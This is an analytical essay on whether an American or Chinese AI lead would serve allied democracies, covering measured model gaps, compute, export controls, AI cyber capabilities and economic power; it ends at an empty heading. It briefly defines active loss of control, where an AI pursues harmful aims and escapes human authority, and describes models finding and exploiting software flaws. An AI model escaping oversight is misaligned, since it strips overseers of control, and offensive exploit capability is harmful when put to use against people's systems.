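# Whether an American or a Chinese lead in AI would serve allied democracies

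## What the question asks

The United States builds the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, followed by China. Allied democracies, meaning those with a security treaty or close security tie with the United States, include most of Europe, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan. They build almost none of the most capable systems, but they will live with whatever the leading country does with its own. Their governments already face decisions that depend on whose lead would be better for them, such as whether to join American export controls on chips, whose models to use in hospitals and armed forces, and whether to press both powers for limits on the technology.

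None of these governments can realistically plan to lead instead. According to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The European Union's programme for very large AI data centres totals about €30 billion, including the private money the EU hopes to attract. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 chips from the American firm Nvidia, so American law can still reach even a national effort of that size. The Bennett School at Cambridge (2026) calls total self-reliance in AI an illusion.

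The choice is therefore between leads held by other countries, and the US government has begun to insist that countries choose. The State Department holds that no country can be a trusted partner in Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on AI supply chains, while taking a serious part in rival initiatives, as Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reported. Some allied leaders reject the choice as posed. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) said as Canada's prime minister that his country was working with other democracies so that it would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning dominant states and the companies that own the largest data centres.

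### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. Compute means the specialised chips used to train and run these models, and the data centres that hold them. A model's weights are the very large set of numbers that store what it has learned. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and gives customers access over the internet, so the maker or its government can cut off that access. Anyone can download an open-weight model and, with enough compute, run it without the maker's consent. Brookings describes the better Chinese open-weight models as near the frontier and very cheap to obtain.

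Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*. They also list milestones that other writers have in mind: AI that equals people at AI research, at the desk-based parts of all science, at cognitive work in general, or at all work, including physical work. They suggest that AI may reach these in roughly that order. The order would matter a good deal to an ally, because a country whose systems speed up its own AI research could pull ahead of everyone else while offices and factories abroad still look much as they did.

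Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. (The Trump administration now prefers "super intelligence" as its word for AI in general, which makes some recent American statements sound more dramatic than they are.)

A middle power is a country with substantial economic or military power that does not build frontier AI at the scale of the United States or China. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, offers the G20 minus those two as a shorthand. Most of the larger allied democracies are middle powers, but some middle powers, such as India, have no security treaty with the United States, and some allies, such as Estonia, have too little power to qualify. Writing about middle powers therefore applies only partly to allies, since an ally that quarrels with Washington over AI must also consider its defence.

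An AI lead means the time by which one country's best AI is ahead of another's, together with its advantage in chips, adoption and foreign customers. A country can lead in some of these and not others, for example by having the best model but losing foreign customers to another country's cheaper model.

### Five tests of being served

"Serving" an ally could mean several things, and much of the disagreement about American leadership comes from people using different meanings. Five of these seem too important to leave out.

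The oldest interest is safety from attack and coercion. In Carney's account, American power long helped provide open sea lanes, a stable financial system and collective security, and allies will want to know whether an AI lead would sustain that protection. AI also adds new dangers. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes middle powers as anxious about their cybersecurity after recent leaps in the models. Coercion can also come from the protector. Carney complained that great powers in general now use tariffs and supply chains as weapons. A lead that deterred Beijing but gave Washington a new means of pressure would serve this interest only partly.

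Frontier access is the permission and the practical ability to use the strongest models, for business or for defence. Price and conditions of use matter, but whether access will last is harder to judge than either. A hospital system that rebuilds its work around a foreign model and then loses access is worse off than one that never had it.

An ally also wants to keep governing itself through its own laws and elections. Brookings warns that countries can keep their formal sovereignty while losing practical control over the systems they depend on. The pressure can come from ordinary trade disputes. Scott (2025), in *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance*, notes that many in Washington regard partners' digital rules as unfair trade barriers against American firms. A country whose parliament drops a law for fear of losing access to a model is not governing itself in this sense, even though its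 constitution is unchanged.

Another test is whether an ally would get a share of the wealth. Negele and colleagues describe a possible world of "AGI-makers and AGI-takers", in which the makers decide who gets the systems and on what terms, and so influence how fast other economies grow. How much this matters depends on how much growth AI brings, and forecasts differ widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom they cite, expects AI to add only 1.1 to 1.6 per cent to GDP over ten years, while others foresee growth well above 10 per cent *a year*. If Acemoglu is right, an ally could get little of the wealth and hardly notice, but if the others are right, its share might matter more than anything except safety.

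The last test is protection from AI accidents and loss of control. Negele and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which a system pursues harmful aims and escapes human authority, from passive loss of control, in which people come to depend on AI too heavily to oversee it. Belonging to an alliance does not protect a country from the active form. That risk depends on how carefully the leading country builds AI and how hard its rival is competing, because developers who fear losing a race may shorten their testing and relax their safeguards.

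An episode from June 2026 shows how a lead in AI can serve allies on safety but fail them on access. The American company Anthropic had announced that it would extend access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), recounts that less than two weeks later the American government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until Washington lifted the order, according to Brookings. A government that can keep a model with strong cyber capabilities away from hostile states can help keep its allies safe, but here the same power left fifteen partners without access to the model, at short notice and through no fault of their own.

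The five can't be added together because they have no common unit. Taiwan's government will probably put safety from attack far above the rest, while a government with no hostile neighbour may not.

### Five outcomes to compare

The usual framing has two outcomes, an American victory and a Chinese one. An ally needs at least five:

1. *A large American lead.* Washington can withhold its best systems, and nobody else has a close substitute to offer. At the far end lies a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority so great that its holder could impose its will on every other state.
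2. *A narrow American lead.* American systems are the best, but Chinese or open-weight systems of similar strength follow within months.
3. *Parity.* Neither country is far enough ahead for the difference to matter to a customer or a general.
4. *A Chinese lead.* Beijing has the strongest systems and sets the terms on which others use them.
5. *A negotiated limit on both.* The two governments agree to restrict how capable their systems become, or how fast, and each can check that the other complies.

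The first outcome differs from the second in whether an ally has an alternative. Winter-Levy and his co-authors call the relevant quantity the "frontier premium", meaning how far the strongest models outperform whatever a country could get cheaply or download for itself. This differs from the gap between America and China, though the two often move together. Leicht points out that if misuse of powerful models became harmful enough, China might have to release fewer model weights. The gap between the two countries' best models would stay the same, but an ally's alternative would get worse.

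The answer depends on the purpose of the lead as well as its size, and neither the United States nor China has settled on a purpose. Leicht identifies three current ideas of winning. A government that expects AI to decide wars will guard its best models, even from allies if it suspects they leak. One that wants economic primacy will sell widely, so allies can buy access. One that wants a sphere of influence will trade access for loyalty, with conditions that may affect an ally's own laws and its dealings with third countries. The same technical lead could be good or bad for allies' access and self-government, depending on which idea prevails.

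### Why "better than a Chinese lead" does not mean "good"

An ally could conclude that an American lead beats a Chinese one on all five tests and still not know whether an American lead is acceptable. Under an American lead, allied countries could still lack reliable access to AI, face pressure over their laws and be exposed to American accidents. Allied citizens have no vote in either country, so the checks that protect Americans from their own government protect allied citizens only indirectly.

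The ranking may also compare the wrong things. In the forum discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a writer who is neither American nor Chinese asks why an outsider should prefer AGI under the American government to AGI under the Chinese Communist Party. One commenter replies that people very rarely face that choice. More often, the commenter suggests, AGI is in America either way, and the choice is between China being six to twelve months behind and three to six months behind. This seems right about most of the policies allies have a say in. Joining an export control, for example, moves the gap by some months. It might also lower the chance of a Chinese lead, but the case for joining has to rest on how much it lowers that chance.

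As an invented example, suppose an ally scores a narrow American lead at 6 out of 10, a large one at 5 (because it leaves the ally less choice and under more pressure) and a Chinese lead at 0, and ignores other outcomes. It puts their chances at 60, 30 and 10 per cent, which gives an expected score of 5.1. A policy then halves the chance of a Chinese lead to 5 per cent, but raises the chance of a large American lead to 60 per cent and leaves 35 per cent for a narrow one. The expected score is still 5.1, so the ally is no better off on average even though its worst outcome is half as likely. Different scores would give a different answer, and an ally that thinks a large American lead is safer than a narrow one should welcome the policy. In either case, the ally has to compare the two sizes of American lead, because knowing that a Chinese lead would be worse isn't enough to judge the policy.

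### Realism and the ally's two fears

Much of the argument for an American lead draws on realism, a school of thought in international relations. Realists start from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could protect them. A state cannot be sure what others intend, so it relies on its own power. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) analyses the resulting problem, which is that what one state does to make itself safer tends to make others less safe. In the AI debate, strategic realism is the American policy of seeking and keeping the lead on these grounds. Leopold Aschenbrenner's "AGI realism" is a stronger version built around superintelligence. A weaker state can add an ally's power to its own by joining an alliance, but it then has two new fears. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, calls them abandonment and entrapment, a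 pair he credits to Michael Mandelbaum. An ally abandons a country by going back on its specific obligation, and entraps it by dragging it into a conflict over interests that the country does not share, or shares only in part. Moving closer to the protector tends to make abandonment less likely and entrapment more likely, and keeping a distance tends to do the reverse.

Snyder thought the dilemma was fairly mild for Cold War Europe. The Europeans depended on American arms far more than America depended on theirs, but Washington had its own reasons to keep Soviet power out of Western Europe, so it was unlikely to leave. AI may change this balance. A country with a very large lead might need its allies' soldiers and bases less. But the American AI industry relies on chipmaking machines, memory and materials from Europe, Japan and South Korea, which gives Washington a reason to stay that it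 did not have in 1984.

The fears of abandonment and entrapment both have current examples. After President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments adopted the phrase "constructive strategic stability". Drezner's *The Middle Power Dilemma?* quotes reporting that officials in Asia and the United States took it to mean that Trump would accommodate China and expected other countries to fall in line. For a government in East Asia, that is the fear of abandonment, however advanced American AI is. The example of entrapment comes from the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, during which Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* describes these as the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. Both states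 also host American forces, so the data centres alone did not bring the war to them. But an allied government that invites American companies to build data centres on its soil, partly to secure access to their models, may be adding to the targets there.

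## Who leads, in what, and by how much

The United States leads China by some months in AI models and by a large multiple in computing power, while China is well ahead in factories, electricity and refined minerals. A single number for "the lead" usually measures only one of these.

### Months between the best models

Testers can express the gap in months by finding the American model that a new Chinese model roughly matches and counting the time between their releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with an index built from many tests. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), evaluated V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model from a Beijing company. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared both models with American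 ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only skills such as finding and exploiting flaws in software.

| Source | What it compares | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months, from release dates |
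| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber only | About 4 months, from release dates |
| UK AISI | Both models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |

UK AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap there seems to have narrowed. A newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, gives some reason for caution. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never gained the power to run any code it liked on the target, which the best American models managed 20 times on average. (It did complete the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts.)

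Other reports describe the two countries as nearly equal. Stanford's 2026 AI Index called the performance gap "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7 per cent, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that in October Bloomberg Intelligence, using different tests, put the gap at 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year.

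A gap of 3 per cent and a gap of several months can both be correct, because models of different ability can score alike on easy questions. In CAISI's May evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 96 per cent on a student mathematics contest, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another computer language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek's model 44. CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and takes the chance of success to be 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It converts ability into points, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

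The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind, compared with eight in CAISI's. DeepSeek has an obvious interest in the smaller number, and CAISI, an American government body, might prefer the larger one. But CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public, and Epoch AI's average is close to its result. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that many developers, including American ones, buy training data aimed at the tests on which they are behind. It judges that Z.ai's newer model is probably narrower than its American rivals.

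Even a careful count in months is approximate. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, explains that new models arrive in steps, so a tester who matches a Chinese model with the next American one above it will underestimate the gap, while matching it with the next one below will overestimate the gap. A count made on the day of a Chinese release also measures the lag at its smallest, since the lag grows until the next Chinese model appears. Outsiders cannot test models that companies have not shown them, and both countries have released newer models since these government tests. Six to eight months seems a fair estimate for general ability, with a smaller gap on some cyber tasks.

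People with a stake in the answer give very different figures. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said in June that America was six to nine months ahead, which fits the measurements. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, put China "nanoseconds behind" while arguing for selling it more Nvidia chips. His claim does not fit the measurements. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter controls on chips and copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Those controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company's forecast needs independent support.

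### Computing power

The gap in compute is much larger. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that favours slowing AI down if safety requires it, estimates that America has roughly 16 times China's computing power for AI and produces about 50 times as much. (The production figure must include chips that American firms design and factories in Taiwan make.) Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's leading chip designer, produces 4 per cent as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. It also cites a study in which America has only about 11 times China's compute even after tighter controls. These ratios are rough, but all of them show America ahead.

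If compute alone determined model quality, China would be about 13 months behind, according to researchers cited by 80,000 Hours. The actual lag is shorter, partly because of distillation, in which a developer puts millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that distillation closes roughly half the gap. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months, though Anthropic is not a neutral source, since it is the company complaining of the copying. Distillation probably helps a follower keep up more than it helps it overtake, because it requires a stronger model to copy. If so, a short Chinese lag is weaker evidence than it seems that China will take the lead.

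Chinese developers depend heavily on American chips. 80,000 Hours expects these to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of the chips legally and smuggle others, but they mainly rent time on chips in other countries. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. A count of computing power by location would credit that cluster to Norway, a NATO member, even though a Chinese company runs it.

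### Use and price

Chinese models have spread further than their developers' revenue suggests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely. It attributes this to low cost, easy customisation and the lack of an American open-weight model that competes on price and performance. The committee wants Washington to act against these models, which gives it a reason to stress their reach, but it also admits that much of the use is hard to track. Anthropic, which sells closed models, stresses that businesses have adopted Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier ones. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Wide use is compatible with low revenue because a free download earns the developer nothing, however much a company then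 uses the model.

A buyer who needs only the level of ability that DeepSeek's V4 Pro offers might save much less by choosing it over an American model than list prices suggest. DeepSeek's list price for V4 Pro was $3.96 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), while Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5.5 was $20, according to the Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. But the two models differ in strength. CAISI made a fairer comparison with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model similar in ability to V4 Pro, and counted the full cost of tasks that both models solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher.

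Allies can also fall back on open-weight models from any country. Epoch AI finds that these models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. That lag may grow because, according to Anthropic, Chinese developers seem to be starting to keep their best models closed.

### Factories, power and minerals

China is ahead in industrial capacity. It produces close to a third of the world's manufactured goods by value and generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), citing Stanford's index, notes that it also leads in robots. Anthropic argues that America can pull away, which gives it reason to play down Chinese strengths, but it lists abundant and cheap energy among them. China is the main refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an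 average world share of about 70 per cent, according to International Energy Agency data quoted by The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper. These minerals include gallium and rare earths, which chip and electronics makers need.

If the largest gains from AI come from software that does research and office work, chips and models will matter most for some years. If they come from robots, or if progress in models slows, China's factories will become a larger part of any lead.

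A government that looked only at benchmark percentages might conclude that American chip controls had achieved nothing. If it looked only at compute, it would expect China to be more than a year behind and could leave its networks unprepared for a Chinese model that arrives in six months. The right measure also depends on how the model will be used. An eight-month gap matters to an agency defending a power grid but probably not to a ministry choosing a model to summarise documents.

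### Where the allies stand

Negele and colleagues found in late 2025 that Europe hosts only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its companies' models lag the frontier by 6 to 12 months. That lag isn't much longer than China's, but Europe has less computing power than China to help it keep up, and some of the infrastructure it hosts serves foreign companies.

Allies are much stronger in chipmaking, where they hold several chokepoints. These are stages of the supply chain controlled by so few firms that their governments can cut others off. American companies usually design the AI chips, which a factory then builds in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, machines coat the disc with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it and etch the pattern into the surface. Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and the coating tools. Only ASML, in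 the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that project the finest patterns. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced chips. South Korean firms dominate high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly.

How long it would take to replace these suppliers is partly guesswork, but China's efforts give some idea. The Dutch and American governments have kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and after seven years of heavy state investment China still cannot make the best chips. ASML needed about two decades to turn early research into a machine fit for mass production. TSMC announced its Arizona factory in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, so one site took more than four years even for a firm that already knew the process. A newcomer would have to learn the process too, and would probably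 need most of a decade.

Memory might take less time to replace, because the American firm Micron also makes the advanced kind. But 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its 2026 AI chips, two years after Washington banned sales of advanced memory to China. Japanese supplies are the hardest to judge because they include so many products. A factory could probably find some chemicals elsewhere within months, but chipmakers need to test a new light-sensitive coating or tool for a long time before using it in production. These positions give allies some bargaining power, though their firms depend on American technology and on minerals that China refines.

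### American export controls

The United States bars or restricts the sale to China of the best AI chips, the machines that make them and, since December 2024, high-bandwidth memory. In January 2026 it loosened some of these controls by approving sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, under licences that officials review case by case. China told its AI companies to hold off buying the H200, to protect its own chip industry. Until November, the largest gap in the American controls was that Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia or Singapore.

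On 15 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing limits (BIS, 2026). Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company.

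The rule also applies to data centres in allied countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises them that they can still have American chips but should check who owns and controls their customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed can fall under the rule if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies. An operator in Oslo or Tokyo may therefore need the US government's permission to serve a customer that its own government allows.

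Two weaknesses could limit the restriction's effect. The threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company might spread smaller rentals across unconnected sites. The legal basis is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had earlier advised that providing computing power fell outside the export rules, and had asked Congress for a law to cover it. But enforcement has worked before. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the country began to require export permits, and Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours.

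Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that export controls and a crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind, only a little more than Epoch AI's average gap since 2023. Data centres that already rent to Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, so models trained under the old arrangements will probably keep appearing well into 2027.

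## How a lead in AI becomes power over other countries

A lead of six to eight months in AI models gives a country power over others only if it can do something important before they catch up, or if they have come to depend on its models. The leader might gain cyber and military capabilities that others lack. It might use its AI to speed up its AI research, so that the lead grows, or its economy might outgrow everyone else's. It might also threaten to withhold models that foreign businesses and governments rely on. If the United States made that threat, it would work better against allies than against China, because allies use American models more.

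### Early cyber and military capability

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and kept from general release. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they tested it at Anthropic in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection and asked the model to find a vulnerability, which is a software flaw that an attacker could use. The model could read the code, form guesses and check them by running the program. Many copies worked at once on different files, starting with those that the model rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then filtered out the trivial reports.

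The model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When another computer reported which data it had received, OpenBSD checked the end of the reported range but not the start. An attacker could crash the machine by choosing a start so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed and the machine tried to write to an invalid address. The thousand runs that turned up this flaw and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000 in total, a tiny sum for a state.

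The larger change was in writing exploits. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Carlini and colleagues had not trained it to do this. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so a country that leads in general AI may acquire a cyberweapon without planning to.

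A government that learns of such a flaw before anyone else can enter foreign systems that contain it or have the flaw repaired. Allies use much of the same software, so a repair made in California also protects a ministry in Warsaw once the ministry installs it. But repairs are slow, and when Carlini and colleagues wrote, software makers had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that progress now depended on how fast people could check, report and repair them.

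Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, disputes Anthropic's account. He denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that the company releases too few details for anyone to check. Contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of the 198 reports they reviewed, but Anthropic was paying them. More independent evidence comes from the British government's tests. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute saw a step up in performance with Mythos Preview and then a similar one with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This supports Anthropic's account of the size of the advance, but also Schneier's point that Anthropic was not alone in making it.

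America did not hold this ability alone for long, at least in finding flaws. Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance* reported that researchers could get the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to match Mythos at finding flaws with some extra prompting. The ability to write exploits has been harder to copy, as Kimi K3's results showed. But Anthropic's tests in September found that GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model, produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The gap still looks wide on long attacks. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

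The leader therefore seems to get a few months alone with each new capability. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht said that an open-weight follower steadily four months behind would put America "on a clock", because terrorists and hostile states would get every dangerous capability four months later. Such a lead helps defenders only if they can repair their systems in that time. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the end, but they think attackers could have the advantage for a time. Open-weight models may also help defenders. In *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*, Metz describes how the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest to find weaknesses in real networks. An ally without the best American model could still use open-weight models to look for weaknesses in its own networks.

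Other military uses will probably take longer. The political scientist James Fearon discusses them in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). For example, better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A country that could fix every vulnerability in its own networks while disabling its enemy's command systems might gain a great deal in the short run, though Fearon does not know whether this is realistic. He guesses that AI will favour defenders in land war, because attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance and fire. Even an excellent design for a drone swarm needs factories to build it and soldiers who know how to use it, so a lead of some months could disappear before any unit received the weapon.

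### AI that speeds up AI research

An AI system that can write code and run experiments can help build its successor. If the successor is better at this work, the next one arrives sooner. The country that starts this cycle first then improves its AI faster than its rival does, so its lead can grow even if the rival makes no mistakes. In the same interview, Leicht describes the worry that a country with a reliable lead, perhaps of 12 months, could use it to gain a compounding advantage in research, software and AI itself, until other countries had lost most of their relative power.

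A calculation, offered only as an illustration, shows how much a lead in months might mean. One measure of an AI system's ability is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need for them. Suppose this length doubles every four months in both countries. A lead of L months then lets the leader's models handle tasks 2^(L/4) times as long:

| Lead | Ratio of task lengths |
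|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 |
| 12 months | 8 |
| 24 months | 64 |

At six to eight months, roughly the present gap in general ability, the ratio is about three to four.

The calculation leaves out the loop because it keeps the doubling time fixed. If AI research cut the doubling time to two months in both countries, a 12-month lead would mean a factor of 64 instead of 8. A lead could therefore become far more valuable without getting longer. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the extra ability is useful. The difference between eight-hour and 64-hour tasks might be decisive in designing a weapon but irrelevant in processing tax returns. The calculation also omits how many copies of a model each country can run, which depends on chips and is where the American advantage is largest.

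The measured gaps do not show a self-reinforcing lead, and the cyber gap that UK AISI measures has narrowed. One reason may be distillation, in which developers train their models on the outputs of better ones. Leicht warns that this works only while the best models remain available to imitate. If American companies kept their strongest systems for their own research, rivals would lose a source of training data, and outside testers could no longer measure the gap. The absence of a widening lead so far is some evidence against a self-reinforcing one, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if companies kept their best systems to themselves.

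### Outgrowing the rest of the world

If two economies grow at the same rate, their relative size stays the same. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains how AGI and capable robots could change this. A country can now invest its output in more machines, but it cannot quickly produce more workers. With AGI and robots it could do both, and the additional labour would produce more output to invest again. The essay represents such growth with the formula

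Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. Its growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast and pulls further ahead. The formula reaches infinity in a finite time, so it could hold only until some physical limit stopped it. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

A second illustration assumes constant growth rates. Suppose a country with 26 per cent of world output, close to the American share, grows by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at 26/74, or 0.35, and rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03 each year. The country produces half of world output after about 4.5 years, when the ratio reaches 1, and nine tenths after about 14 years, when it reaches 9.

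This assumes, without giving a reason, that the rest of the world would keep growing at 3 per cent while trading with a country growing ten times as fast. If other countries copied and bought enough of the new technology to grow by 15 per cent, the leader would need about 8.5 years to pass half and 26 years to pass nine tenths. The shares also don't show absolute amounts. Even at 3 per cent growth, the rest of the world would be about 50 per cent richer after 14 years. An allied government might therefore lose almost all its bargaining power while its citizens became better off.

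Forethought argues that if countries trade freely, the size of the whole trading bloc determines how fast its members grow. America produces about 25 per cent of world output, so it could not outgrow the countries producing the other 75 per cent if they traded with one another. It would first need more than half of world output, which Forethought thinks plausible after AGI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take America's share to about 70 per cent.

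America and its allies together already produce more than half of the world's output, so as a bloc they could try to outgrow authoritarian countries by denying them AGI. But some members of the bloc could later try to outgrow the rest in the same way. Forethought gives the example of 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. A common ideology or binding promises might prevent this, and Forethought finds the argument about ideology fairly convincing. A smaller ally might want more assurance than a shared belief in democracy.

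### The power to refuse access

A country that leads in AI can gain power over an ally without outgrowing it, if the ally comes to depend on its models. A bank or an army starts to use a foreign model because it is good and affordable. It then reorganises its work around the model, and its people lose practice in the old methods. The longer this goes on, the harder it becomes to do without the model. Eventually the government that controls the supply may get what it wants just by hinting that it could cut off access. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call the general pattern "weaponized interdependence", in which a state uses its control over a central point in a network to coerce those who depend on it.

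*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares relying on foreign AI to relying on foreign air power. A country that buys modern fighter aircraft but cannot design and build them will always depend on a foreign supplier, and if it flies them from another country's airfield, it can lose access to the airfield too. The user of a closed model may be in a weaker position than the buyer of an aircraft, because the user does not hold a copy of the model.

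Washington's June 2026 order showed that the US government can end foreign access to a model at short notice. Leicht expects, however, that a country seeking economic dominance would rarely cut off supply and would instead adjust it quietly, as large oil producers do. With AI, this could mean releasing models to foreigners later, or giving them less computing power when it is scarce.

How much pressure this creates depends on how good the nearest substitute is and how quickly users can switch to it. It also depends on how much a cut-off would hurt the leader, whose companies would lose revenue and might permanently lose the customers to China. An ally could also lose only some of its access. Leicht distinguishes access for ordinary businesses from access for governments and defence. He thinks Washington would find it hard to justify, on security grounds, refusing allied firms a model that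 every American firm can buy. Defence versions are different, because Washington can demand strict security standards and checks for links to China. An ally might therefore have excellent office software but second-rate cyber defence.

China has less of this power now. Leicht notes that China cannot realistically run a restrictive export policy while it is behind in both chips and models. Its open-weight models are also hard to withdraw once released, though Beijing could stop the release of the next version.

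### The case for a decisive strategic advantage

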